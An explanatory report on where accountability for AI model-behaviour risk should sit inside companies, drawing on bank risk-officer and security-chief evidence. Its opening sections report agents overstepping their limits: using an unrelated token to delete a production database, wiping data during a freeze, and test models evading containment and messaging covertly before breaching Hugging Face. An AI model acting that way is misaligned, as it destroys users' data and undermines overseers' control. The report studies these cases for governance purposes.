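# Where responsibility for model-behaviour risk should sit inside AI developers and deployers

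## What model-behaviour risk is and who could answer for it

Model-behaviour risk is the risk of harm from what an artificial intelligence (AI) model does, including unintended actions, deception and unsafe answers. It concerns both developers, which train models, and deployers, which use a model, usually someone else's, in their own products or operations. Each company must decide which executive is responsible for the model's behaviour, whom that executive reports to, who sets the budget and what the executive has the authority to stop. Banks have faced similar choices about financial risk since the 1990s, and large companies have faced them about computer security. A good part of the evidence comes from their experience because AI companies have only a few years of their own.

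The risk became more pressing once models turned into agents, which can search files, write code, use login keys and contact outside services as well as return text. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes these abilities in its account of a case from April 2026. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, had a coding agent working in a staging environment, a copy of its system meant for testing. The agent ran in the tool Cursor, on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. When a credentials problem blocked its task, it tried to fix the problem by itself. According to Techzine, it used an access token intended for one limited function, which in practice gave broad permissions over the company's cloud systems. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the agent had found the token in an unrelated file, and that it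 deleted a storage volume holding the live database, with the backups close by. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Reservations and customer records were lost until the cloud provider, Railway, recovered them.

### How it differs from a breach, a bug and a broken law

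The agent at PocketOS was the company's own tool and held a working token, so nobody broke in. A security breach means that someone gained access without permission, and the usual defences look for intruders, stolen passwords and hostile code. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data-security vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases of this sort, all with damage but no attacker.

"Ordinary software fault" is also a poor description. When a program has a bug, an engineer can usually find the faulty line, reproduce the error and correct it. The conventional software at PocketOS worked as written. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway's interface at the time carried out a delete command immediately, with no way to undo it. The error was the choice to send the command, which came from a trained model, and no engineer can find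 and remove a line of the model responsible for that choice. Plain instructions do not reliably prevent such errors either. In July 2025, Replit's agent wiped a live database with entries on more than 1,200 executives during a declared freeze on changes (Fortune, 2025).

An agent can cause harm without breaking any law, for example by destroying a week of bookings, or breach a data-protection rule without hurting anybody. Even where the harm is obvious, the law can leave open who is liable. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, found no clear answer when no human told the agent to act.

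One event can fall under several of these headings. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. This was a security breach for Hugging Face, and for OpenAI it was also a failure of model behaviour. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) treats it as crucial that no one had specifically authorised the actions.

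Public reports of smaller cases have accumulated. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched open sources for real incidents of AI systems covertly pursuing goals their users did not share. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) reports that they collected nearly 700 cases, including unauthorised deletions of emails and files. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) counts more than 300 reports in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June. These figures cover only what people noticed and made public, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent misbehaves per task, and some of the rise may reflect heavier use.

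### Why it has no obvious owner

Inside a developer, researchers shape a model's tendencies through training, while product teams choose its instructions, tools and permissions. Security staff see traces of the model's behaviour in their logs. Lawyers usually hear about a problem last, when a customer complains or a regulator writes.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives some idea of how much training and setting each contributed. The rate of serious unauthorised communication between agents rose over one training run that fed into the main model involved. But when OpenAI later ran the model with the instructions and software of its public ChatGPT product, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. A research head responsible only for the training and a product head responsible only for the setting could each blame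 the other, with some justification.

Nobody was clearly responsible for the warnings before the breach either. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, which responders traced to the message board, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation need not stop. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident. The security team closed the route it had found and rebuilt the affected software, and the tests resumed. By OpenAI's own account, the leaders in charge of that response did not know that the message board existed or what the traffic between agents meant. Within a week the agents were inside Hugging Face. Such signals look clearer in hindsight,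 and nobody can show that a single owner would have put them together. Still, OpenAI lists weak escalation (passing a warning to someone with the power to act on it) among the contributing factors. Most of its remedies are technical, such as tighter isolation of test machines, wider monitoring of the models' reasoning and more alignment training, but they also include clearer rules on when to escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

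When a deployer is involved, there can also be gaps in responsibility between companies. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed an industry that was connecting agents to live systems faster than it was building safeguards. Railway changed its interface so that customers can undo a deletion within 48 hours. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident, and its readers asked why anyone had given an agent the power to delete the volume. Blaming the agent is a weak defence. Brinsa reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors and expects responsibility to rest with the people who wrote the instructions and granted the authority.

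### Doing the work, answering for it, checking it

It helps to distinguish "responsible" from "accountable" when designing an organisation, although people use the words interchangeably in everyday speech. Whoever does a piece of work is responsible for it, and many people can share that responsibility. The accountable executive is the one named person who must answer for the outcome, even when others did the work.

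Suppose a developer wants its agents not to delete customers' records. An engineer trains the model to stop and ask when its credentials fail, a product manager limits what its access tokens allow, and a security analyst monitors the commands it sends. Each is responsible for one safeguard. If a deletion happens anyway, the accountable executive has to explain it to the board, including any gap between the safeguards that no one on staff was assigned to watch. Someone who neither built the safeguards nor answers for the result should check whether they exist and work, since anyone who did either would be judging their own work.

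The finance standards body FMSB (2026) reports that risks other than market and credit losses are best owned by the decision-makers closest to where they arise, with challenge from experts outside their team. It also reports that when several teams share a risk and nobody is accountable from end to end, problems persist or come back. These findings rest on practitioners' judgement, gathered through discussions, and not on measurements. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) similarly argues that AI companies are often unwise to split ultimate responsibility between two or more executives, because doing so dilutes it.

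### The three lines

Many large companies divide risk work into three lines, the first two of which belong to management. The first line takes the risk and manages it day to day. The second supports the first with expertise, and also monitors and challenges it. The third is internal audit, which must be independent of management. It examines the other two lines and reports to the board.

The scheme's origin is unclear. Schuett traces the first explicit mentions to 2003 and says the scheme became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators began to recommend it. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of respondents said their organisation followed it, but there seem to be no good studies of whether it reduces risk.

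Under Schuett's plan for AI companies, research leads and product managers form the first line, with the chief scientific officer or chief technology officer above them. The risk management team and the legal and compliance team form the second. Internal audit is the third, and a research laboratory without an audit team would have to create one or give the task to at least one person.

Some teams do not fit neatly into the first or second line. Lawyers who only advise belong to the second line, but those with the power to ensure compliance are doing first-line work. The safety team is harder to place. Schuett notes that technical safety, ethics and policy teams could take on second-line duties, but generally advises against it, partly because such teams rarely think of themselves as risk managers. A safety team that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests is also helping to build the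 product, so if it judges whether the training worked, it is reviewing its own work. A company might create an in-between line for the safety team, as some banks have tried under names such as "1.5" and "1B", but FMSB's *Spotlight Review 3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023) warns that such splits can fragment responsibility and cause disputes over mandate.

### The candidates

The three lines group teams but don't specify which individual should answer for model-behaviour risk as a whole. Candidates include the chief risk officer (CRO), who oversees risk across the company, and the chief information security officer (CISO), who protects its systems and data. The CISO often reports to the chief information officer (CIO), who runs the company's computer systems. Other candidates include the general counsel, who is the senior lawyer, and the chief AI officer, who leads the company's use of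 AI.

| Candidate | Main strength | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Head of research | Can change the behaviour at its source, in training | Earns credit for more capable models, sooner |
| Head of safety | Knows best how models misbehave | May have built the safeguards in question, and may depend on research for staff and computing power |
| CISO | Has people on call and can cut off access | Often works for the CIO, whose projects the CISO has to question |
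| CRO | Can weigh this risk against others and take it to the board | Owes the job to a chief executive who wants growth |
| General counsel | Knows the company's duties and sees the complaints | Defends the company, and so may prefer less disclosure |
| Chief AI officer | Sees the company's AI projects together | Usually has the task of spreading AI through the company |
| Chief executive | Can overrule any team and move money | Also answers for revenue and launch dates |
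| Board committee | Can press for the removal of a chief executive | Represents investors who want returns, and relies on executives for its information |

The people with the most power over a model's behaviour also lose the most if its launch is delayed. The CRO and the general counsel lose less, but they learn about the model from others and may not know what to ask. A board committee cannot be the accountable executive, because its members work part-time and manage nobody, but that executive can report to it.

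Schuett deals with this by making the executives in charge of research or product development accountable for the risk itself, and the chief risk officer (CRO) accountable for the company's process for managing it. This is workable in principle, but after an accident an executive and the CRO could each truthfully say that their own part was in order. Deployers have fewer people to choose from, since most have no head of research who could retrain the model.

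### Where the risk officer and the security chief came from

Two of the candidates hold posts that barely existed before the 1990s. James Lam became chief risk officer at GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric, in 1993, and is widely regarded as the first person with that formal title. Lam told Insurance Business that the title came about because Lam needed business cards and the boss had not thought of one. "Chief information officer" was coming into fashion, so Lam proposed "chief risk officer" by analogy. The job covered risk management, back-office operations and business strategy. According to the chapter *Organizational responses to risk* (2009), the new officers then competed for precedence with internal auditors, insurance specialists and credit controllers who already did parts of the work.

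The post of chief information security officer began after a theft at the American bank Citicorp. Intruders got into its funds transfer system and moved about $11 million, a crime that came to light in June 1994. The bank lost only $400,000, but the affair was about to become public, and the board told the chief executive to hire a security executive, according to SecurityWeek's *CISO Conversations*. The bank hired Steve Katz, who arrived in 1995. A recruiter had told him that nobody had used the title before, according to ISC2's *First CISO Steve Katz Passes Away* (2023). Katz began by visiting the bank's 20 biggest customers to explain what had happened, and Citicorp lost none of them.

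Katz always saw the CISO role as one about business risk and thought it should report to the CRO or the chief executive. Most companies put it under the CIO. Katz told SecurityWeek about a dispute over a new system in which the CIO threatened to fire Katz, who replied that the CIO could go ahead, but only after Katz had spoken to the board. The magazine acknowledges that the story may be apocryphal. Even so, it illustrates the weakness of the post, since the CISO may object to new systems that the CIO wants running, and the CIO can fire the CISO.

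These histories are fair comparisons because a CRO or CISO is in much the same position as anyone who takes charge of model behaviour. Each oversees a risk that other people create while earning the company's money, and has to persuade or overrule colleagues who are often more senior. Companies have also placed CROs and CISOs in different parts of the hierarchy for 30 years, so researchers can compare those arrangements.

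The comparison with banks is weaker on measurement. A lender can use decades of defaults to estimate the loss to expect from a class of loans, set a limit in money and see when someone has exceeded it. Lam's early work was on economic capital, which expresses different kinds of risk in a common unit. Model behaviour has no comparable record of losses. Jaworski (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used language models to classify 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 companies listed in the UK. In 2025, 41.2% of the reports mentioned AI as a risk, but only 4.3% did so with any substance, and only seven reports in the whole collection, which begins in 2020, disclosed a harm. Companies may well have suffered harms that they did not report. Either way, an officer in charge of model behaviour will more often have to win disputes on judgement, where a bank's CRO can often settle them with calculations,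 so the officer's formal standing and powers matter more.

The comparison with security chiefs is weaker when it comes to the source of the risk. Security chiefs mostly face outside attackers, and nobody in the company gains when an attacker gets in, whereas model-behaviour risk comes from the product itself. Persistence is part of what makes an agent worth paying for, but OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident happened partly because the agents did not give up on tasks that appeared impossible. Reducing the risk can therefore mean limiting something the company wants to sell. In that respect the officer is more like a bank's CRO, who also has to restrain the activity that brings in revenue.

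### The parts of any arrangement

An officer's job title matters little compared with their reporting line, which ties them to the person or body that sets their pay, assesses them and can remove them. Much of the officer's independence from control by the people whose decisions they check depends on this line. The next most important factor is resources, which for AI include computing power as well as money and staff, because a team needs to run a model to test it.

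Decision rights are recognised powers to approve, delay or stop something. A right to be heard is easily mistaken for one. Under guidance from the FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, a chief risk officer (CRO) should report to the firm's governing body on its exposures, challenge any plan that exceeds the risk the body has agreed to accept, and advise on pay policy. These duties do not, on their own, give the CRO the power to stop a plan.

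Assurance means that people outside the chain of command check that safeguards exist and work. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows for such people at the highest level of responsibility. It asks developers to allocate responsibility for systemic risks at five levels. The summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists the management body in its supervisory role, or another independent body such as a council, before the executives.

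A legal duty can stop a company from quietly changing the other parts when they become inconvenient. British financial firms must get the regulator's approval before a senior manager starts, and must write down which of the firm's affairs that person will manage. The larger firms also map their reporting lines, according to a guide from the insurance profession's CII, and the managers have a personal duty of responsibility.

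## Bank risk officers: what the reporting line did and did not change

A superior can influence a risk officer's judgement without giving orders. If a chief executive whose bonus follows trading profits also sets the chief risk officer's (CRO's) pay, the CRO risks losing pay with every objection. The chief executive also has a say in promotion, and risk staff who hope for a better-paid job on the business side have reason to stay friendly with the people they check. A superior can also dismiss a risk officer, but seldom has to, because one dismissal is enough to warn the rest of the department. A chief executive who edits the CRO's reports, or sits in on every conversation between the CRO and the directors, can also soften warnings before they reach the board.

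An invented example shows how this can silence an honest officer. A bank can take a position with a 90% chance of gaining $20 million and a 10% chance of losing $500 million. Its expected value is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 500, or minus $32 million, so the bank ought to refuse it. But an officer who objects would lose, say, $50,000 in bonus and goodwill. If the bank goes ahead anyway, there is a 10% chance that the loss occurs and the officer gains a reputation for having been right, worth $300,000. The expected reward for objecting is therefore $30,000. Since the officer would lose $20,000 on average by speaking up, the officer keeps quiet.

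A risk officer may fare even worse when an objection succeeds. After the bank turns the position down, nobody sees the $500 million it might have lost, and nine times out of ten a rival visibly makes $20 million.

Suppose the officer now reports to someone with no stake in the position, and the cost of objecting falls to $20,000, so the officer objects. Whether the objection succeeds depends on who hears it and what the officer has the power to stop. If it succeeds one time in four, the bank is better off by an average of $8 million, compared with $32 million if it always succeeded. A reporting line mainly affects the officer's willingness to object, whereas most of the research measures how much risk the bank took or how much money it lost, which also depend on whether the objection succeeds.

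### When a veto is not enough

The officer in that example can only advise. In *Financial Risk Management*, Landier, Sraer and Thesmar gave a hypothetical risk manager a veto, which many real risk managers lack, and asked when it would still fail to restrain a trader.

In the paper's model, a trader picks one of two assets and a risk manager approves or refuses the purchase. Each asset makes money in one of two equally likely states of the world and loses money in the other. The two are worth the same on average, but asset 1 is riskier, with a bigger gain and a bigger loss. Before choosing, the trader sees a public signal that predicts the state correctly more often than not. A trader acting only in the firm's interests would follow the signal, but this one shares in the gains and not the losses, and so leans towards asset 1 whatever the signal.

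The risk manager also earns something if the asset pays off and nothing if it fails, but has to weigh this against the cost of tying up capital that other traders could have used. That cost varies, and the risk manager learns it only after the trader has chosen. A purchase that goes against the signal is less likely to pay off, so the risk manager approves it less often. Much of the restraint comes from the trader anticipating this, because a trader who expects a refusal may not bother to propose the bad asset.

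Let p be the chance that the signal is right. Let g₁ and g₂ be the trader's rewards when asset 1 or asset 2 pays off, h₁ and h₂ the risk manager's, and F(x) the chance that the cost of capital is below x. When the signal favours the safer asset, the trader follows it if

p × F(p × h₂) × g₂ > (1 − p) × F((1 − p) × h₁) × g₁.

Each side of the inequality is the chance that the asset pays off, times the chance of approval, times the trader's reward. If the inequality fails, the trader always proposes the riskier asset, and the risk manager can catch only some of the purchases.

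In an invented example, the signal is right 70% of the time, the cost of capital is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the risk manager earns 1 whenever an approved asset pays off. The risk manager then approves 70% of purchases that follow the signal and 30% of those that go against it. The trader follows the signal as long as the riskier asset's reward is less than about 5.4 times the safer asset's, since (0.7 × 0.7) ÷ (0.3 × 0.3) ≈ 5.4. Changing one assumption at a time changes that limit a lot.

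| Arrangement | Highest ratio of the trader's rewards, riskier asset to safer, at which the trader still follows the signal |
|---|---|
| Every purchase goes through | 2.3 |
| Risk manager earns the same from either asset | 5.4 |
| Risk manager earns twice as much from the riskier asset | 2.7 |
| Same pay from either asset, but the signal is right only 55% of the time | 1.5 |
| Same pay from either asset, plus an extra capital charge of 0.1 on purchases against the signal | 8.2 |

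Doubling the risk manager's reward from the riskier asset removes nearly all the benefit of having a risk manager. This is the formal case for independence, and Landier and colleagues conclude that risk managers cannot be an effective counterweight if they receive much of the gain on what they supervise. But independence can fail even when the risk manager's pay is flat. If the bank makes the trader's bonus more sensitive to large gains, or if the assets themselves become riskier, the trader's rewards can exceed the limit within which independence works.

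The extra capital charge is the strongest remedy in the model, and it always works if it is high enough. But setting it requires knowing which purchases are dangerous. When markets put an abnormally low price on risk, a charge based on market prices shrinks just as the bank needs it most. Some banks did not try to set such a charge. UBS, a Swiss bank with heavy subprime losses, admitted in 2008 that it had passed its cheap funding on to its business units without adjusting for how they used it.

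The trader can also offer the risk manager favours in return for approval, such as a lucrative job on the trading side, which is the kind of favour Landier and colleagues have in mind. With the numbers above, suppose the trader earns 10 from the riskier asset and 2 from the safer one, a ratio of 5, which is just inside the limit. Following the signal is worth 0.98 to the trader on average, and defying it is worth 0.90. But if the trader can give the risk manager 0.7 in return for approval, the risk manager will always approve, and the trader keeps an average of 2.3. Landier and colleagues point to Société Générale, where Jérôme Kerviel, who had moved from the back office to trading, caused a loss of about €5 billion. The bank's internal inquiry mentioned collusion by a support employee assigned to Kerviel's work.

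This trading floor has no chief executive or board, and so no reporting line, which means the link to reporting lines is an inference, though a short one. Whoever sets the risk manager's pay decides the size of h₁, and a superior who profits from the riskier asset has little reason to keep h₁ low. If the risk manager reported to someone without that interest, the risk manager's pay would be protected, but the change would not alter the trader's pay, improve the information, or stop the trading desk from offering jobs.

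### Banks whose risk officers reported to the board

The most direct test of the reporting line is *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012). It compares how US banks were organised in 2006, the last full year before the crisis, with their shareholder returns from July 2007 to December 2008, so the crash cannot have caused the structures. The regressions also controlled for size, capital, lending, deposits, market valuation and earlier returns.

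The sample of 372 banks was large enough to test whether having the CRO on the executive board made a difference to returns, and Aebi and colleagues found no difference. They could study the reporting line at only 85 banks, because they had to collect the details by hand from annual reports and smaller banks did not give them. Seven of the 85 had a CRO who reported directly to the board, six had one who reported to the chief executive, and the other 72 fell into neither group.

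The estimated effects are very large. In the main regression, banks whose risk officer reported to the board returned 24 percentage points more than the 72, and those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive returned 28 points less. For comparison, the average bank among the 85 lost 26% of its value. Across five versions of the regression, the advantage of reporting to the board ranged from 24 to 33 points, and the disadvantage of reporting to the chief executive ranged from 28 to 37. Return on equity (profit relative to the owners' capital) showed the same pattern.

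These results survived several checks, including one that accounted for how each bank had fared in the market crisis of 1998. But the gap of about 52 points between the two arrangements rests on only 13 institutions, so one unusual bank in either group could shift it considerably. Nor did anyone assign the reporting lines at random. A board cautious enough to want its own line to the risk officer may also have kept the bank away from bad mortgages, in which case that caution, rather than the reporting line, would explain the better performance. Aebi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule this out. To do so, they would have needed a valid instrument, meaning some outside influence on reporting lines that affected performance in no other way.

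In a less quoted result from the same regressions, having a board risk committee was associated with returns 31 points lower, but each meeting it held during the year was associated with returns about 5 points higher. On those figures, a committee had to meet at least seven times a year to be associated with better returns than having no committee, and the average committee met about four times. The same small sample and doubts about cause apply, but the result does suggest that a CRO gains very little by reporting to a committee that hardly ever meets.

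*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) studied 72 large US bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007, and built a risk management index from six items. Four concern the chief risk officer (CRO): whether the bank had one, whether the CRO was an executive officer, whether the CRO was among the five best-paid executives, and how the CRO's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two are whether the board's risk committee had an independent director with financial experience and whether it met more often than average. None of the six records whom the CRO reports to, although people often cite the index in favour of independent risk officers. The paper combined the items into one score using principal component analysis, which set their weights according to how they varied together.

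In the first draft, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) did record whether the bank's main management-level risk committee reported to the board or to the chief executive. This item covers a committee, not the CRO, and they kept it out of the main index because they found no information for more than a quarter of the observations.

The main measure of risk was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher on the index before the crisis had about 11% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, the reduction was between 5% and 13%, depending on the method. The 13% figure comes from comparing each bank with itself over time, so a permanently cautious culture at some banks cannot explain it. Effects of this size are much more believable than those for the 13 banks.

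The index's pay data are also weak. Companies had to disclose pay only for their five best-paid executives, and the CRO was one of them in about a fifth of the observations. For the rest, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed that the CRO earned just less than the fifth-highest executive, and where a bank had no CRO they generally used the finance chief's pay. They argue that this makes an effect harder to find, which may be right, but one of the main signs of the CRO's standing is still mostly a guess.

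Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a bank may cut its risks and promote its CRO at the same time after a scare. Ellul and Yerramilli concluded from further tests that such changes could not explain the whole result. They also found that the banks hit hardest in 1998 did not strengthen their risk functions any more than other banks did afterwards, which suggests that a bank's underlying attitude to risk shapes both its risks and its controls. By 2008 every bank in the sample had a CRO or someone the researchers counted as an equivalent, so simply having the post cannot explain why some banks came through better than others.

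### What happened when the law required a risk officer

The Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of July 2010, removed some of the choice that makes these comparisons hard to interpret. Publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets had to set up a board risk committee with an independent chair, a threshold Congress raised to $50 billion in 2018. The Federal Reserve's rules under the Act, finalised in March 2014 and in effect from January 2015, required banks with at least $50 billion in assets to have a CRO. According to *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), the CRO must have experience in evaluating the bank's risks and must report directly to both the chief executive and the risk committee. The duties listed in Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* include setting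 policies and monitoring whether managers keep to risk limits, but none amounts to a veto.

A law that forces banks to appoint chief risk officers (CROs) is a better test of whether CROs reduce risk than a comparison of banks that chose their own structure. If cautious banks are the ones that choose to appoint CROs, banks with CROs will do better in a bad year even if the CROs have no effect, because those banks also lend more carefully. Suppose a law then makes bolder banks appoint CROs and changes nothing else about them. If their risk falls by more than it does at other banks, the new officers are a plausible reason. If it does not, the earlier gap probably came from the cautious banks' general caution.

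Balasubramanyan and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences. They took the change in risk at banks that had to add a committee or a chief risk officer, and subtracted the change at banks of similar legal status that already had one. This removes the effects of the end of the recession and the rest of the Dodd-Frank Act, provided that they affected both groups equally. Their main measure of risk was how much a bank's share price moved from day to day.

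For committees, they also compared banks just above the $10 billion line with banks just below it, reasoning that the two groups are much alike. They could not do the same for CROs because too few banks had assets near $50 billion.

The researchers found no sign that the new committees reduced risk. At the banks that had to appoint a chief risk officer (CRO), share-price volatility ended up higher, relative to the comparison group, by about 23% of the typical level. This result is fragile because only four banks had to add a CRO, against 19 that already had one. Volatility had also risen more during the crisis at the banks that already had officers or committees, so it could fall further afterwards. When the researchers dropped 2008 and 2009 from the data, the effect of the CROs was no longer significant.

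The researchers later extended the data to 2018. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023), they ran 120 versions of the analysis with five measures of risk. The required committee or officer was associated with significantly lower risk in 3% of them and significantly higher risk in 14%. The other 83% showed no significant effect. The researchers concluded that the mandates had no significant causal impact on risk.

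This does not contradict the finding about the 13 banks, because it tests something else. Balasubramanyan and colleagues could not tell from public filings whether a CRO reported to both the chief executive and the committee, so they recorded only whether the bank had one. The double reporting line in the American rule therefore remains largely untested. They also counted an executive as a CRO only if the title contained the word "risk", so a bank whose chief credit officer already did the job might have appeared to create a new post when it had only changed that officer's title. Still, the study does not support the idea that appointing someone with the right title makes a company safer.

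The lack of effect may be because some banks filled the post but gave it no power. Others may have listened to their new officers and found that they could safely take more risk. *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2022) argues that this second response is rational. Shareholders want a bank to take the right amount of risk, which can be more than it takes now, and a board that trusts its risk measurements may choose to take more. The paper also found no evidence that risk committees lowered risk, either in the crisis or in the years after a bank added one.

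Balasubramanyan and colleagues also cite the sociologists Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, who found that banks used more derivatives after hiring a CRO. The sociologists attribute this to moral licensing, people's tendency to relax their own restraint once they feel they have done something virtuous. At a bank, traders may worry less about risk when someone else is responsible for managing it.

Banks could easily comply on paper. The average bank's annual report used the word "risk" 170 times in 2005 and 322 times in 2015, but the increase was unrelated to the mandates, according to Drexel LeBow's *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*.

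Stulz and colleagues did find some support for direct contact. The 14 bank risk committee chairs they interviewed thought it important to have their own access to the leaders of the risk team. The interviews gave little sign that meeting without the chief executive caused serious tension. Regulators also often talked to the chairs and had considerable influence on what the committees discussed. Part of the influence a CRO gains from a direct line to the board may therefore come from the bank's supervisor, and most AI developers have no equivalent supervisor.

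### Goldman Sachs, MF Global, HBOS and Silicon Valley Bank

Inquiries into individual banks show more of what happens between an objection and a decision. They are a biased sample, because nobody holds an inquiry into a bank that avoided a loss. Stulz (2022) warns in *Risk Management Failures* that a large loss doesn't prove risk management was bad, because some decisions that lose money were reasonable at the time. Likewise, good results don't prove that a bank managed its risks well.

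Goldman Sachs made a record profit in 2007, while several rivals were writing off billions, even though its head of risk did not report to the chief executive or the board. Craig Broderick reported to the chief financial officer, David Viniar. In December 2006, after the mortgage desk had lost money for about ten days in a row, Viniar called traders and risk staff together, and the bank started to reduce its exposure to subprime mortgages. This arrangement plausibly worked because Viniar did not run the trading desks, so he had no trading record to defend, and he had current information from a separate staff who checked the value of the desks' positions every day.

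US Senate investigators took a harsher view of Goldman in their 2011 report on the crisis, accusing the bank of selling mortgage securities to clients while betting against those securities. Goldman's arrangements protected the bank, and research that judges banks by their share prices and profits would count that as a success. This seriously limits how far such research applies to AI, where much of the harm from a model's behaviour can fall on people outside the company.

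Jon Corzine became chief executive of MF Global, a New York futures broker, in 2010 and built up a large position in the bonds of weaker euro-area governments. Michael Roseman, the chief risk officer, warned Corzine and the board that the position was growing too big and could drain the firm of cash. The board still approved a higher limit for it. In early 2011 the firm replaced Roseman with Michael Stockman, who reported to the chief operating officer. The position grew to more than $6 billion, and MF Global filed for bankruptcy that October with over $1 billion of its customers' money missing.

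A subcommittee of the House of Representatives investigated and in November 2012 laid most of the blame on Corzine. The important argument had taken place before Stockman took over with a weaker reporting line, when Roseman still had access to the board. The directors preferred the view of a chief executive who had once run Goldman Sachs, so the case is not mainly about the reporting line. It is difficult to prove from outside whether the objection cost Roseman the job, but everyone else at the firm could see that Roseman objected and then left.

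HBOS, a British bank that failed in October 2008, raises doubts about the people to whom risk officers report. FCA and PRA's *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), the official inquiry by Britain's two main financial regulators, describes a simple bank that chased growth in corporate lending and overseas, and relied on funding that could disappear. Profits had grown by double digits in all but one year up to the end of 2006, and analysts admired the bank until early 2007. The regulators blamed managers for having no strategy that could cope if conditions changed, not for failing to predict a global crisis. UK Parliament's *Failure of HBOS linked to "colossal failure of senior management"* (2013) reports a parliamentary commission's estimate that losses in three divisions alone would have made the bank insolvent, whatever happened to its funding.

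According to the FCA and PRA inquiry, the board had too little experience and knowledge of banking and failed to create a culture that balanced risk against return. Even a fully independent risk officer would have been explaining loan concentrations to directors who were poorly equipped to judge them, while the results looked excellent.

The commission judged that the risk staff had low standing compared with the heads of the lending divisions. Paul Moore, who was in charge of regulatory risk, lost his job in 2004 and later told a parliamentary committee that this followed his warnings about the bank's sales culture. HBOS denied it, and a review it commissioned from the accountants KPMG did not uphold his complaints. In their 2015 report, the regulators said that HBOS amply illustrated the case for Britain's later rules on senior managers' personal accountability.

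For much of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer to do the reporting. Its CRO gave up the role in April, and the bank did not name a successor until the end of December, although the federal rule required a bank of its size to have a CRO. During those eight months, interest rates rose quickly and the bank's large holdings of long-term bonds lost value. The bank failed on 10 March 2023, after customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in a day.

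The vacancy was probably not the main cause, because the bank had bought most of those bonds in 2020 and 2021, when it did have a CRO. The Federal Reserve's review of April 2023 found that the bank had broken its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In the spring of 2022, when its model showed another breach, managers changed an assumption about how long customers would keep their deposits. This lowered the reported risk, but the bank still held the same bonds. The review also noted that senior executives' pay depended on short-term earnings and not on risk measures. The vacancy meant one fewer person to object, but the bank's earlier record gives little reason to think an objection would have succeeded.

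### How much to expect from a reporting line

A reporting line to the board can make it easier for risk officers to object, and it gives directors a source of information that the chief executive does not control. These benefits are worth having, and the line costs little to set up. The direct evidence that it also reduces losses comes from 13 banks, which is enough to favour this arrangement over an otherwise equal one but not enough to base a system of control on.

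The reporting line also has to hold in practice, not just on the organisation chart. If the CRO formally reports to the board but the chief executive still recommends the CRO's bonus and can arrange their departure, the CRO risks almost as much by objecting as before. Goldman's experience suggests that a superior's interests and information can matter more than rank. A finance chief who gains little from a particular launch might give the officer in charge of an AI model's behaviour more support than a distracted board would.

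An officer who is willing to speak still faces other obstacles. HBOS's directors were poorly equipped to judge a warning, and MF Global's directors heard one and approved the trade anyway. An AI developer would be in the same position if none of its directors could follow the results of a safety test, or if a launch went ahead by default unless the board stepped in. In the example of the $500 million loss, reporting to a neutral superior was enough to get the officer to speak, but three in four objections still failed. For more objections to succeed, the directors need to understand the subject and the officer needs some power to stop the transaction while they decide.

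## Security chiefs: reporting lines and data breaches

Although a bank's risk officer seldom reports to the trading desk, a security chief (CISO) often reports to the chief information officer (CIO), whose systems the CISO has to criticise. An AI company would create much the same relationship if it put the person in charge of model behaviour under the head of research.

### A superior who decides what gets fixed

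Companies judge CIOs largely on delivering systems on time and keeping costs down, and security work can hurt both. For example, if the CISO's staff find a flaw in the billing system, fixing it takes engineers away from a project the CIO has promised to other executives, and billing may have to go offline for a night. The delay and the outage count against the CIO immediately, whereas the flaw does no visible harm unless an attacker finds it. The CIO also decides which fixes come first, and can postpone this one for months without rejecting the CISO's advice. If the directors hear about security only through the CIO, they may never learn that the fix was postponed.

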